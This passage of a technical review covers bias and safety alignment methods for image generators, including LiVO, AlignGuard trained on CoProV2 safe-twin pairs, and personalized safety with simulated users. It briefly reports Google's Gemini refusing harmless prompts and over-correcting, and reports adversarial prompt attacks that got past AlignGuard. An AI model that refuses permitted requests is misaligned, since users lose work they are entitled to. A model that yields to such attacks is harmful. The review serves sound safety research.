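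The rule also checks for bias in only one direction. It counts women among the doctors, but doesn't check which jobs or traits the model assigns to women. The paper describes prompts such as "A photo of a Black person" to test the other direction, but the researchers left them out because they had no classifier to sort images by career or character.

CLIP's gender labels seem reliable. CLIP's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports gender accuracy above 95% for every racial group in a dataset of photographed faces. The best evidence for generated faces comes from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026), which used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" so that the right answer for each face was known. CLIP got the gender right for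 99.9% of the 1,832 faces. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) also reports close agreement between CLIP and human annotators on generated images.

CLIP looks much less reliable in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), which compares it with DeepFace, another classifier, on 140 people in generated pictures of doctors. DeepFace agreed on only 36% of the people CLIP classified as female. However, DeepFace classified just 13 people as female, and it may be the less accurate of the two. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured its gender accuracy at 92.7%. The disagreement also wouldn't have changed the label, because CLIP's figures imply that about 24% of the doctors were women and DeepFace's imply 9%, both far below 50%.

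Race is harder to label than gender. CLIP labeled 95.3% of the generated faces correctly, but that test had only four racial groups. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups, whereas LiVO includes Latino people. Faces generated from prompts that name a race are probably also easier to classify than faces from a plain prompt. In *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025), CLIP chose the correct one of seven racial categories for only 26% to 45% of real photographs of people at work, depending on the wording. The reference labels came from another classifier, so some of those errors may not be CLIP's. Still, there is little reason to trust race labels near the 20% threshold.

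The choice of categories can also change CLIP's labels. In a test in the original CLIP paper, the model put many photographs of children and teenagers into categories such as "criminal" or "animal". Adding a "child" category greatly reduced these errors. A classifier with five races and no Middle Eastern category has to assign a Middle Eastern face to one of the five, and that choice affects the groups' shares.

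Even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have to choose the target proportions. Five equal racial shares probably match no country's population, and an equal gender split doesn't match many professions. For "a successful person", an equal split is easy to defend because there is no obvious statistic to follow. For a nurse in a particular country, a user might reasonably want the actual proportions. The principle "Please ensure gender equality" doesn't specify which target to use, so the 1/N rule applies equal shares to every prompt.

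### Nothing stops the model at parity

LiVO's loss uses one pair at a time and has no term for the share of women among all the doctors the model draws. Its margins stop the training on a pair only when the denoising errors have moved far enough, regardless of how many doctors are women. The labels also stay fixed, so if women are preferred for "doctor" at the start, those pairs still push towards women after the model has reached an equal split.

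Wang and colleagues report that the model overshoots, producing images skewed towards the groups that used to be rare. To correct this, they apply the equality principle to a random half of the images and leave the other half to the original model. In the invented example, the original model draws 80% men, so the mixture is balanced only if the images made with the value encoder show 80% women. If they show 100% women, the mixture has 60% women.

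With five races, parity means 20% each, and the remedy often can't reach it. In the example, 58% of the doctors the original model draws are White. That model still produces half of the images, so White doctors make up at least 29% of the mixture even if the value encoder never leads to one. In the real figures, the gap between the most and least frequent race averaged 56.9 percentage points across the test prompts before training, so the largest group averaged at least 56.9% of the images. Half of that is over 28%, well above 20%.

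The researchers call their remedy "a crude trick". In their example of English teachers, LiVO produced images of all five races, but not in equal numbers. The remedy also does little for someone who wants a single picture, because that picture will be drawn from either the original skewed distribution or the reversed one.

### How much the gaps narrowed

The paper's main measure of bias is the gap in percentage points between the most and least frequent groups, so a gender gap of 56 means a 78 to 22 split. The CLIP scores here are for the equality prompts.

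| Method | Gender gap | Race gap | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unmodified | 56.3 | 56.9 | 21.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, principle added to the prompt | 43.4 | 55.2 | 19.2 |
| Fair Diffusion | 2.9 | 49.9 | 20.0 |
| Value encoder trained on preferred images only | 37.6 | 45.2 | 19.9 |
| Value encoder trained with the DPO variant | 46.6 | 48.8 | 16.7 |
| LiVO | 33.7 | 33.4 | 20.1 |

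LiVO has the smallest race gap in the comparison, but its gender gap of 33.7 still means a split of about 67 to 33. Fair Diffusion almost removes the gender gap without using preference pairs. A developer lists the groups in advance, and the method steers images towards the under-represented ones during generation. It does little to reduce the race gap, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its images also have artefacts, such as men with unnatural hair. The human experts scored it 29.7 out of 100 for keeping the prompt's meaning, compared with 77.3 for LiVO, although the two have nearly the same CLIP score.

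CLIP helped set the training labels and also measured these gaps, so a consistent error in CLIP could distort both. The human evaluation partly guards against this. Based on the experts' labels, unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 74.6, Fair Diffusion 39.7 and LiVO 25.5, on a scale where 0 means equal shares. LiVO did only about 1.5% worse on new careers and descriptive words than on those in its training data.

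The rejected images seem to matter more for race than for gender. Compared with training on the preferred images alone, LiVO narrows the race gap by a further 12 points and the gender gap by only 4. Just adding the principle to the prompt achieves more than half of LiVO's improvement on gender, but hardly any on race.

The DPO variant repeatedly drew Indian women for "medical assistant", which suggests another weakness of these labels. Stable Diffusion already draws mostly women for that job, so the rule should have favored men. For "moral person", the variant again drew only Indian women. Wherever men and White people dominate the images for a prompt, both principles are likely to favor a picture of an Indian woman. The value encoder could therefore have fit many preference pairs by learning that one answer, whatever the job in the prompt.

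### Over-correction in Google's Gemini

Correcting for skew without regard to context can produce historically inaccurate images, as happened with Google's Gemini app in February 2024. Users received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and the app appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. About three weeks after launching the feature, Google paused its ability to generate images of people. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable".

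Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not describe the training data, so the episode is evidence about the danger of over-correction, not about preference pairs in particular.

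Wang and colleagues argue, citing an article about Gemini, that LiVO avoids over-correction by leaving prompts unrelated to its principles alone. But for equality, the retriever mainly checks whether the prompt involves people. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 could therefore trigger an equality principle, and so could Raghavan's example of "a Black teacher in a classroom", where the user has already chosen the race. The paper's equality test prompts don't cover such cases, because they all ask for the face of a person with some job or trait.

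### Setting the target directly

To make balanced training images for LiVO, Wang and colleagues only had to name a group in the prompt. A developer could do the same for each request, drawing the group at random in the desired proportions, without any pairs or training. They don't compare LiVO with this simpler approach.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar system. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares of skin tones or the proportions in a region, and a language model rewrites the prompt into a version for each group. By default, the system uses global statistics where they exist. *FairGen* (2025) guides the image during generation and also allows any target distribution. It explicitly leaves open which distribution is fair. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) mostly uses equal shares but supports other targets.

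Other recent methods do involve training. *Debias Anything* (2026) uses an adapter to connect a frozen generator to a vision-language model, then steers a batch of images towards target proportions. The correction therefore applies to the set of images, which is where the bias appears. In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the text encoder so that a neutral prompt is no closer to one group than to another. They also found that the noise-prediction network, which LiVO leaves frozen, amplifies the encoder's skew.

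Even when a target is stated, it is hard to reach. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a correction may work at one guidance scale, the setting for how closely an image follows its prompt, and fail at another. In pictures of several people, a single correction for the whole image also tends to make everyone look alike. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön instead give each person a random gender and race and steer each one separately. In one of their tests, the person matched the assigned race 71% of the time and the assigned gender 81% of the time. With the image generator FLUX.1-Dev, their method improved the racial balance for 29 of the 30 occupations tested, but it worsened the gender balance for five, and CEOs remained almost entirely one gender.

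## Rewriting a harmful prompt into a safe twin: CoProV2 and AlignGuard

To make LiVO's safety pairs, a researcher had to delete the toxic words from every prompt by hand. Liu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the prompts instead. Their dataset, CoProV2, pairs each of 23,690 harmful prompts with a harmless rewrite, or safe twin. The developer generates a picture from each prompt with the image generator they want to make safer, and the two pictures become a preference pair. The AlignGuard method trains on these pairs. Because the process is automatic, nobody inspects the pictures before training.

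### From a concept to two pictures

The pipeline starts with 723 harmful concepts, each a word or short phrase such as "knife", "riot" or "concentration camp". They fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. For each concept, the language model Mistral-Nemo-Instruct writes captions of up to 15 words. Its instructions require every caption to include the exact concept word and describe an offensive, violent or sexual scene. The model then follows a second instruction to rewrite each caption as its safe twin.

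The concepts and the second instruction come from an older dataset, CoPro. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built it in *Latent Guard* to train a filter that blocks harmful prompts before the generator produces an image. In their example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". Because both prompts mention a man, the filter can learn that the murder makes the first one harmful.

Images are harder to match than sentences. Liu and colleagues say the rewriting keeps changes in meaning to a minimum, but their instruction is to write "a very positive statement", which can even be opposed to the original. A picture of a kiss differs from a picture of a murder in mood, lighting and probably setting. Ruan and colleagues object to prompt-edited pairs because the whole picture changes along with the harm, and that objection applies even more strongly here. A model could match the preference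 in many of these pairs just by generating more cheerful pictures.

The model could also use the concept word as a shortcut. Harmful captions must contain the word and their safe twins must avoid even its synonyms, so a word like "knife" should appear in training almost only in prompts where the model learns to leave something out. The instruction for harmful captions even lists harmless uses of a word, such as children playing with fake guns, as bad outputs. Liu and colleagues note that a kitchen with knives is a safe picture, but their pairs do little to teach the model this. They tested the trained model on captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, but not on harmless prompts written to include the concept words, which would have tested for the image equivalent of over-refusal.

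### Why the loss has two terms

Training uses each pair of images twice. Write $x^+$ for the aligned image, $x^-$ for the violating image, $p_u$ for the unsafe prompt and $p_s$ for its safe twin. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ as the standard DPO loss for image generators, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p_u) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p_s)$$

The first term trains the model to draw the kiss when the prompt describes a murder. On its own, this rewards the model for drawing pictures that don't match the prompt. The second term uses the same two pictures with the prompt for a kiss, so the preferred picture also matches the prompt.

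The labels in the second term are also more reliable. If an image labeled as violating is harmless, the first term steers the model away from a picture that matches the prompt. The second term's label is still correct, because the picture of a kiss suits a prompt about a kiss better than the other image does.

When Liu and colleagues removed the second term, the CLIP score fell from 32.3 to 30.8 and the FID rose from 71.0 to 74.8. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. Both measures got worse, although the paper's text describes the CLIP score as rising and the FID as falling. The share of inappropriate images also rose, from 7% to 16%, which is more surprising because the term is meant to protect ordinary image generation. Perhaps the model avoids a violating image more thoroughly when it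 is trained to do so under two different prompts.

Neither term includes ordinary prompts unrelated to harm. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a separate safety module on a similar dataset and add captioned everyday photographs so that the module learns to do nothing when a prompt is harmless.

### Seven adapters merged into one

Liu and colleagues found that performance dropped as they trained on more concepts at once, so they trained a separate adapter for each category. These adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen network. Training each adapter took about two hours for Stable Diffusion on a single GPU and about 18 hours for the larger generator SDXL.

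Adapters can interfere with each other when a model loads several at once, so the researchers merged them into one, neuron by neuron. They ran 100 unsafe prompts through each of the seven adapters and, for each neuron, counted the prompts on which each adapter responded most strongly. The merged adapter copies the neuron from the adapter with the highest count. For example, if the violence adapter responds most strongly on 40 of the 100 prompts and no other adapter does so on more than 20, the merged adapter copies that neuron from the violence adapter.

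The merged adapter left 7% of images inappropriate, compared with 14% when the researchers simply averaged the weights. A single adapter trained on all the categories left between 16% and 22%, depending on the category. (The paper gives its average as 16%, which must be a mistake, since no category was below 16% and most were well above it.)

The seven adapters were less specialised than their names suggest. The hate adapter cut the rate for sexual prompts from 54% to 11%, while the adapter trained on sexual content only cut it to 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, and that hateful prompts may contain sexual slurs. Another possible explanation is that the "very positive" rewrites taught every adapter much the same shift towards pleasant pictures. A simple test would be to give the adapters gloomy but harmless prompts, such as a funeral in the rain,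 and check whether the images are more cheerful than the prompts describe.

Before releasing a model, a developer can fold the merged adapter into its weights. Image generation is then as fast as before, and users can't switch the safeguard off as they could with LiVO's value encoder. They could still remove it by retraining the model, perhaps unintentionally. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on data with the unsafe images removed. When they later fine-tuned it on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. They did not test AlignGuard, so it is unknown whether its training is equally fragile.

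### How many images the classifiers flag

Liu and colleagues measure safety with the inappropriate probability, a metric from *Safe Latent Diffusion*. It is the share of images flagged by at least one of two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet. According to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Q16 turns an image into a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and matches it against a fixed set of stored embeddings. Q16 flags the image unless it matches the stored embedding for safe content. NudeNet detects nudity, which Q16 does not cover.

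The table shows the percentage of images flagged for three sets of harmful prompts. I2P has 4,703 prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion, and Unsafe Diffusion has 932 human-written prompts. FID and CLIP score are for ordinary COCO captions.

| Generator and method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unmodified | 51 | 36 | 52 | 69.8 | 33.5 |
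| with Safe Latent Diffusion | 27 | 19 | 30 | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| with ESD-u | 22 | 25 | 21 | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| with UCE | 33 | 30 | 38 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| with AlignGuard | 7 | 11 | 16 | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| SDXL, unmodified | 49 | 31 | 47 | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9 | 8 | 11 | 75.2 | 34.7 |

AlignGuard has the lowest rates by a wide margin, but the comparison isn't quite even. AlignGuard trained on all the prompts and images, while ESD-u and UCE, which edit a model's weights to erase named concepts, received only the seven category names. The researchers had a good reason for this, since a model can also score well on this metric by drawing nothing recognisable. When they gave UCE all 723 concepts, only 2% of its images were inappropriate, but its CLIP score fell to 3.1 because the images no longer had anything to do with the prompts.

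The 7% is also about as low as the metric can go and still be useful for measuring safety, because the two classifiers flagged 6% of the images that unmodified Stable Diffusion generated from ordinary COCO captions. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports an even higher false positive rate of roughly 9% for I2P prompts.

AlignGuard also did well on concepts not in its training data, the kind of test that LiVO lacked for toxic content. On 8,000 prompts from 200 new concepts, the share of flagged images fell from 41% to 6%. AlignGuard did less well on the two sets of human-written prompts, which suggests that some of its success on CoProV2 depends on the style of the generated captions.

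Liu and colleagues describe the loss in image quality as small. Their FID rises by 1.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by 6.3 for SDXL. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) report a larger rise for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 32.3 to 38.8 on 3,000 COCO captions. The starting values differ so much that the two teams must have computed FID differently, which makes it hard to say how large the loss is.

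FID and CLIP score can also miss mistakes in the details of an image. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) checks for these with TIFA, which uses questions about each image to test whether the objects, numbers and actions in the prompt are there. AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's score from 79.1 to 75.9. The score for activities dropped the most, from 72.3 to 66.9, while counting improved slightly. Yousaf and colleagues' own safety method lowered the overall score by a similar amount, 3.4 points, so the loss is not unique to training on preference pairs.

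### A safe twin or a refusal

Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments a fixed apology produced higher safety scores than GPT-4's tailored answers. For the preferred image in the pair, Liu and colleagues tried two visual versions of a refusal: a plain black image and a warning sign placed on top of the violating picture.

| Preferred image | Flagged as inappropriate (%) | FID | CLIP score |
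|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 21 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Warning sign | 16 | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Safe twin | 7 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The safe twin clearly gave the best safety results. The black image gave poor results on everything, including ordinary captions, probably because it looks unlike anything the generator normally draws. A language model that learns to apologize only has to produce more text of a familiar kind, but a small adapter has to change the generator much more to turn thousands of different prompts into black rectangles, and that change evidently affects harmless prompts too.

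The warning sign did not get a fair test. Unless the sign covers the harmful parts, the preferred image still contains what the training is supposed to remove, so the classifiers may flag the model's images even if it has learned to imitate the preferred images perfectly. The warning sign still did slightly better than the safe twin on both quality measures. A better test would have used a sign on a blank background as the refusal and counted how often it appeared for harmful and harmless prompts.

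The choice also affects users, because someone who asks for a riot and gets a street party may not realise that the model changed the request on purpose. With a refusal, they would at least know that the model had deliberately not done what they asked.

### Are the violating images harmful?

CoProV2 labels each image according to the prompt that produced it, but the classifiers flag only about half of the images generated from unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues give the rate as 43% in one table and 51% in another, without explaining the difference. If the same rates hold for the 15,690 training prompts, about 7,700 to 8,900 of them produced an image labeled "violating" that neither classifier would flag.

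This is still better than CoPro's 23%. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) found nearly the same rate, 22.3%, with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Liu and colleagues attribute CoPro's result to the language model that wrote its prompts. For CoProV2, they used a new instruction that requires offensive scenes and includes examples for words with both harmless and harmful meanings.

Many of the unflagged images may actually be harmless. One of the instruction's examples of a good harmful caption describes a silver gun gleaming on a dark table, and most people would not object to an accurate picture of that. One of the prompts printed in the paper describes people selling weapons in an alley, which the generator could easily draw as an ordinary market stall.

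The classifiers also miss a lot of harm. *UnsafeBench* reports an F1 score of 0.665 for Q16 and NudeNet combined. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.665 means that about a third of the flagged images are safe and about a third of the unsafe images are missed. In the benchmark's hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the others.

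Error rates like these allow a rough correction. If $f$ is the share of images flagged, $m$ the share of harmful images missed and $a$ the share of harmless images wrongly flagged, the true share of harmful images is

$$h = \frac{f - a}{1 - m - a}$$

The classifiers flagged 49% of the images that unmodified Stable Diffusion generated from CoProV2's hate prompts. With Q16's error rates, $h$ is (0.49 − 0.166) / (1 − 0.306 − 0.166), or about 61%. On this estimate, both explanations are partly right: the classifiers miss some of the hateful images, but almost 40% of the violating examples are harmless. The estimate is rough because Q16's error rates were measured on other images and may not hold for CoProV2. After AlignGuard's training, only 6% of the images for hate prompts are flagged, which is below the assumed false positive rate of 16.6%, so the formula would give a negative share of harmful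 images.

Settling the question would require people to look at the unflagged images. A random sample of 400 would give the share of harmful ones to within about five percentage points. The raters should see the prompt and have more than two labels to choose from, since an image can lack the harm because it is unrelated to the prompt or because it shows the scene without the violence. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a suitable scheme, with separate labels for images that show the harm fully, show it partly, are safe or are not relevant. Its 20 annotators rated 400 images to check a VLM's labels. The VLM agreed with the human majority on 82.6% of the images that received enough votes, when "safe" and "partly" were counted as one label.

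Just switching to another classifier wouldn't resolve the problem. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images and found agreement ranging from 59.0% to 89.2%. Lee and colleagues had a VLM score images from 1,000 CoProV2 prompts, and only 4.4% got an unsafe score of 0.05 or less. This suggests that Q16 and NudeNet are missing harm, although the threshold is so strict that an image scoring 0.10 would fail it despite probably being harmless.

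Comparisons between training methods are more reliable than the absolute rates. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.943 between Q16 and GPT-4o safety scores on prompts about violence, across models and settings. AlignGuard's lead over ESD-u is therefore probably real, even if neither percentage is exact.

The aligned half of each pair is unchecked too, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers flag it. Later datasets have stricter checks. Meng and colleagues generate several candidate images for each safe prompt and discard any that automatic detectors flag. A VLM then removes images that don't match the safe prompt, and people judge whether each remaining image is an ideal safe version of the original request. This brings back the human labour that CoProV2 was designed to avoid, though people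 only review images that pass the first two checks.

### The effect of more data

Liu and colleagues also trained AlignGuard on parts of CoProV2. They write that performance declined as expected with less data, but their numbers don't show a steady decline.

| Share of the training data | Flagged as inappropriate (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 72.9 | 27.3 |
| 25% | 16 | 71.9 | 27.3 |
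| 50% | 17 | 72.8 | 27.2 |
| 100% | 7 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

Increasing the training data from a tenth of the dataset to half made the model less safe. Only the full dataset beat the smallest one, and by just three points. The CLIP scores follow an even stranger pattern, staying almost identical for the three smaller sets and then jumping by five points for the full one. A smooth effect of data size is unlikely to produce this pattern, so something else may have differed between the full run and the others, such as a training or evaluation setting. The results might also vary a lot between runs, and the paper gives only one figure for each size.

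Finding out whether the other 90% of the pairs are worth generating would take several runs per size, each on a different random subset. If they aren't, a developer could make only about 1,600 pairs, few enough for people to check every one.

### Later tests and alternatives

Other teams have since used both the dataset and the trained models. The most worrying results come from attacks with deliberately disguised prompts. Liu and colleagues tried four attack methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With AlignGuard, 7% to 12% of the images were inappropriate, compared with 43% to 67% for the unmodified model. But they built the attacks from CoProV2's own test prompts. Yousaf and colleagues attacked the Stable Diffusion 2.1 version of AlignGuard with other prompt sets, and an average of 36.5% of the attacks succeeded in tests that focused on sexual content.

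All of these tests also used old generators, and Liu and colleagues tested nothing newer than SDXL. Friedrich and colleagues compared 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. A method like AlignGuard therefore has more unsafe content to remove from newer generators.

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) object to fixed preference pairs. The violating images in CoProV2 come from the model before training, so the pairs may not cover new kinds of unsafe images that the model starts to make as it changes. Kumar and colleagues instead have the model draw several new images for each prompt during training. A scoring model shifts the meaning of harmful prompts towards safe descriptions, then compares each image with the prompt. Training favours the images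 that score above the average for their prompt. They tried this with Liu and colleagues' prompts and with prompts about nudity alone.

Kumar and colleagues' method cut the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also raised the score on GenEval, a test of how well images follow their prompts, from 42.1% to 47.8%, whereas AlignGuard made prompt-following slightly worse. Some of that gain probably comes from the harmless training prompts, which they wrote in the style of GenEval.

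Lee and colleagues use CoProV2 only to tune and test their system, and they don't train the generator. A language model rewrites each risky prompt when the user submits it, the generator draws the new version, and a VLM checks the result. If the image fails, the system tries again. On CoProV2's test prompts, the classifiers flagged 4% of the images, against 7% for AlignGuard, though both figures are near the floor of the metric. The system's advantage is clearer on harmless prompts, since it left 97.7% of COCO captions unchanged and the generator drew them exactly as before. A developer can also adjust its strictness by changing one threshold, while AlignGuard would need new training. However, anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the rewriter, whereas AlignGuard's changes stay in the weights.

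## Whose idea of safety: simulated users and human raters

Lee and colleagues' system lets a developer choose how strict to be, but every user then gets the same setting. LiVO and AlignGuard also apply one standard to everybody, so an adult horror fan and a five-year-old who ask for zombies both get a picture without them. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose giving the generator a description of the user along with the prompt. Their training dataset, Sage, has 44,100 preference pairs for 1,000 simulated users.

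### From a profile to a preference pair

Each simulated user starts as a set of sampled attributes: age, gender, religion, mental health and physical health. The language model GPT-4.1-mini uses these to infer what such a person would ban or allow across seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. Three other categories (illegal activity, copyright infringement and political misinformation) are banned for everyone.

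The images don't depend on the user. For each of 810 harmful concepts, GPT-4.1-mini writes detailed harmful prompts and rewrites each one to remove the harm while keeping the scene's layout and style. This should isolate the harm better than CoProV2's "very positive" rewrites. The image generator FLUX.1-dev then draws both versions, and three rules determine the preferred image:

- If the prompt is the safe one, the safe image wins, whoever the user is.
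- If the prompt is harmful and the user bans the concept, the safe image wins.
- If the prompt is harmful and the user allows the concept, the harmful image wins.

For the prompt "A terrifying zombie wanders around the street, looking for blood", the zombie picture is labeled preferred for a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content, and dispreferred for a five-year-old girl who bans all seven categories. These labels follow from how the dataset is built, but for harmful prompts they also depend on GPT-4.1-mini's guess about the user.

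To condition the generator, Lei and colleagues have a language model summarise the profile and the two lists in a sentence or two. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns the summary into a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector enters the image network through cross-attention, the step at which each region of the picture takes in information from the prompt. An adapter adds a second branch to this step:

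$$Z' = A_t + A_u$$

Here $A_t$ is what the frozen network computes from the prompt, $A_u$ is what the adapter computes from the user vector, and the rest of the network takes their sum $Z'$ as input. Training changes only the adapter, using the DPO loss for image generators with the user vector as an extra input. Adding a user requires a new vector but no further training, and image generation takes about 6% longer.

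### What the adapter achieved

The table shows the five profiles that Lei and colleagues used for testing, with the share of images that Q16 and NudeNet flagged when SDXL generated them from Sage's harmful prompts.

| Profile | Simulated user | Bans | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Man, 35, hearing impairment | Only non-consensual content | 39.0 |
| L2 | Woman, 60, Christian, depression | Self-harm, sexuality | 32.9 |
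| L3 | Man, 20, Christian, depression | Similar to L2, but tolerates some violence | 29.1 |
| L4 | Man, 19, Buddhist, visual impairment | Hate, propaganda, violence | 15.8 |
| L5 | Girl, 5, intellectual disability | All seven categories | 9.6 |

The classifiers flagged 58.0% of images from unmodified SDXL and 46.5% from SDXL with AlignGuard, which the paper calls by its earlier name, SafetyDPO. The lead over AlignGuard is doubtful, though, because Lei and colleagues retrained AlignGuard on Sage and got a much weaker model than the original. On CoProV2's prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 36.3% of the retrained model's images were flagged, while Liu and colleagues reported 7% for the original. With the strictest profile, 12.9% were flagged on the same test.

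The 35-year-old with the permissive profile bans almost nothing, so he should get nearly everything he asks for. Yet a VLM found harmful content in only 33.0% of the images for his profile, against 84.2% for unmodified SDXL. Three categories are off limits for everyone, but if the test prompts cover all ten categories evenly, that would explain only about half of the gap. The adapter seems to have learned a general shift towards safe pictures, which the profile makes larger or smaller.

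Lei and colleagues also measured how often images followed a user's rules. To pass, an image had to contain nothing the user banned and clearly show any allowed content that the prompt requested. With the adapter, 68.4% of SDXL's images passed, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, AlignGuard with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt to suit the user. For users absent from training, the figures were 65.2% and 54.4%. Adding the profile to the prompt worked badly, partly because the generator began to draw the person in the profile.

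An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separates the effects of the two kinds of information about the user. The pass rate was 22.1% without any training, 38.4% with only the demographic profile, 51.2% with only the lists of banned and allowed categories, and 64.3% with both. The lists therefore account for most of the gain, and a developer could get them by asking each user to tick seven boxes. That would allow 128 different standards without collecting anyone's religion or medical history. It isn't clear why adding the profile helps so much, since the lists alone determine whether an image should pass. The judge, again GPT-4.1-mini, also saw the profile, which may have influenced its verdicts.

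Three experts reviewed 300 image-text pairs and mostly confirmed that the harmful images showed the intended concept and that the rewrites removed it. Experts also agreed with the automatic judge on 84% of 120 pass-or-fail decisions. Neither check covers Sage's new step, which infers a list of bans from a person's attributes, and nobody asked people with those attributes, such as a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression, what they would want to ban.

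### Would the real person agree?

A language model's picture of a group may be a stereotype. There is little reason to expect a person with a hearing impairment to like graphic images, or a visually impaired Buddhist to want propaganda banned, so the model must base these preferences on something other than the traits it was given. Lei and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "algorithmic stereotyping" and recommend that real systems rely on settings that users choose themselves.

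The best evidence that this happens comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave four language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with what those people had said. The questions included abortion, the death penalty and whether it is ever justifiable to dodge a fare. To measure stereotyping, they used the share of variation in the answers that group membership explains:

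$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

A value of 0 means that knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 means that the group determines the answer. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. These are extreme cases, and in most of the tests the median exaggeration was between 3 and 14 percentage points. But the exaggeration appeared for almost every model and question, and the larger models were no better.

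The models also failed to predict individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues compared them with a simple table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On American attitudes, the best model only matched the table. On values across 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. When asked for probabilities, the models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well, so a simulated population can resemble the real one even when its individual answers are wrong.

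Religion, one of Sage's attributes, seems particularly hard to simulate. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. A perfect match scored 100, and assuming that every answer is equally common scored 0. The best model scored 40.8. When the prompt specified how religious the group was, the models' scores fell by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions. They also varied only one attribute at a time, because too few respondents shared several. Sage combines five, and there is no comparable evidence on how well that works.

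Other studies report mixed results. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), adding demographics to the prompt helped models approximate human ratings of text, and the approximations were generally no worse for rare groups than for common ones. But the models struggled with ratings of conversation safety, where people disagreed with each other and personalisation would be most useful. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that changing a simulated person's age, gender or student status made little difference, which is the opposite failure to stereotyping. Its simulated participants also reached moral judgements similar to people's but attributed different motives.

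These results may be compatible. Political views, for which Chen and colleagues found some of the largest exaggerations, have well-known stereotypes, while student status has few. If that explains the difference, Sage probably overstates the effect of religion, and its bans for people with a hearing impairment may be close to arbitrary.

### How far real raters disagree

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked people directly how harmful they found generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images with their prompts: 450 that may show bias, 300 that may be sexually explicit and 250 that may be violent. The images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. The 637 raters fall into 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities.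 Each person rated about 50 images from 0 to 4, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought others would find it. Every image has ratings from at least 20 of the 30 groups.

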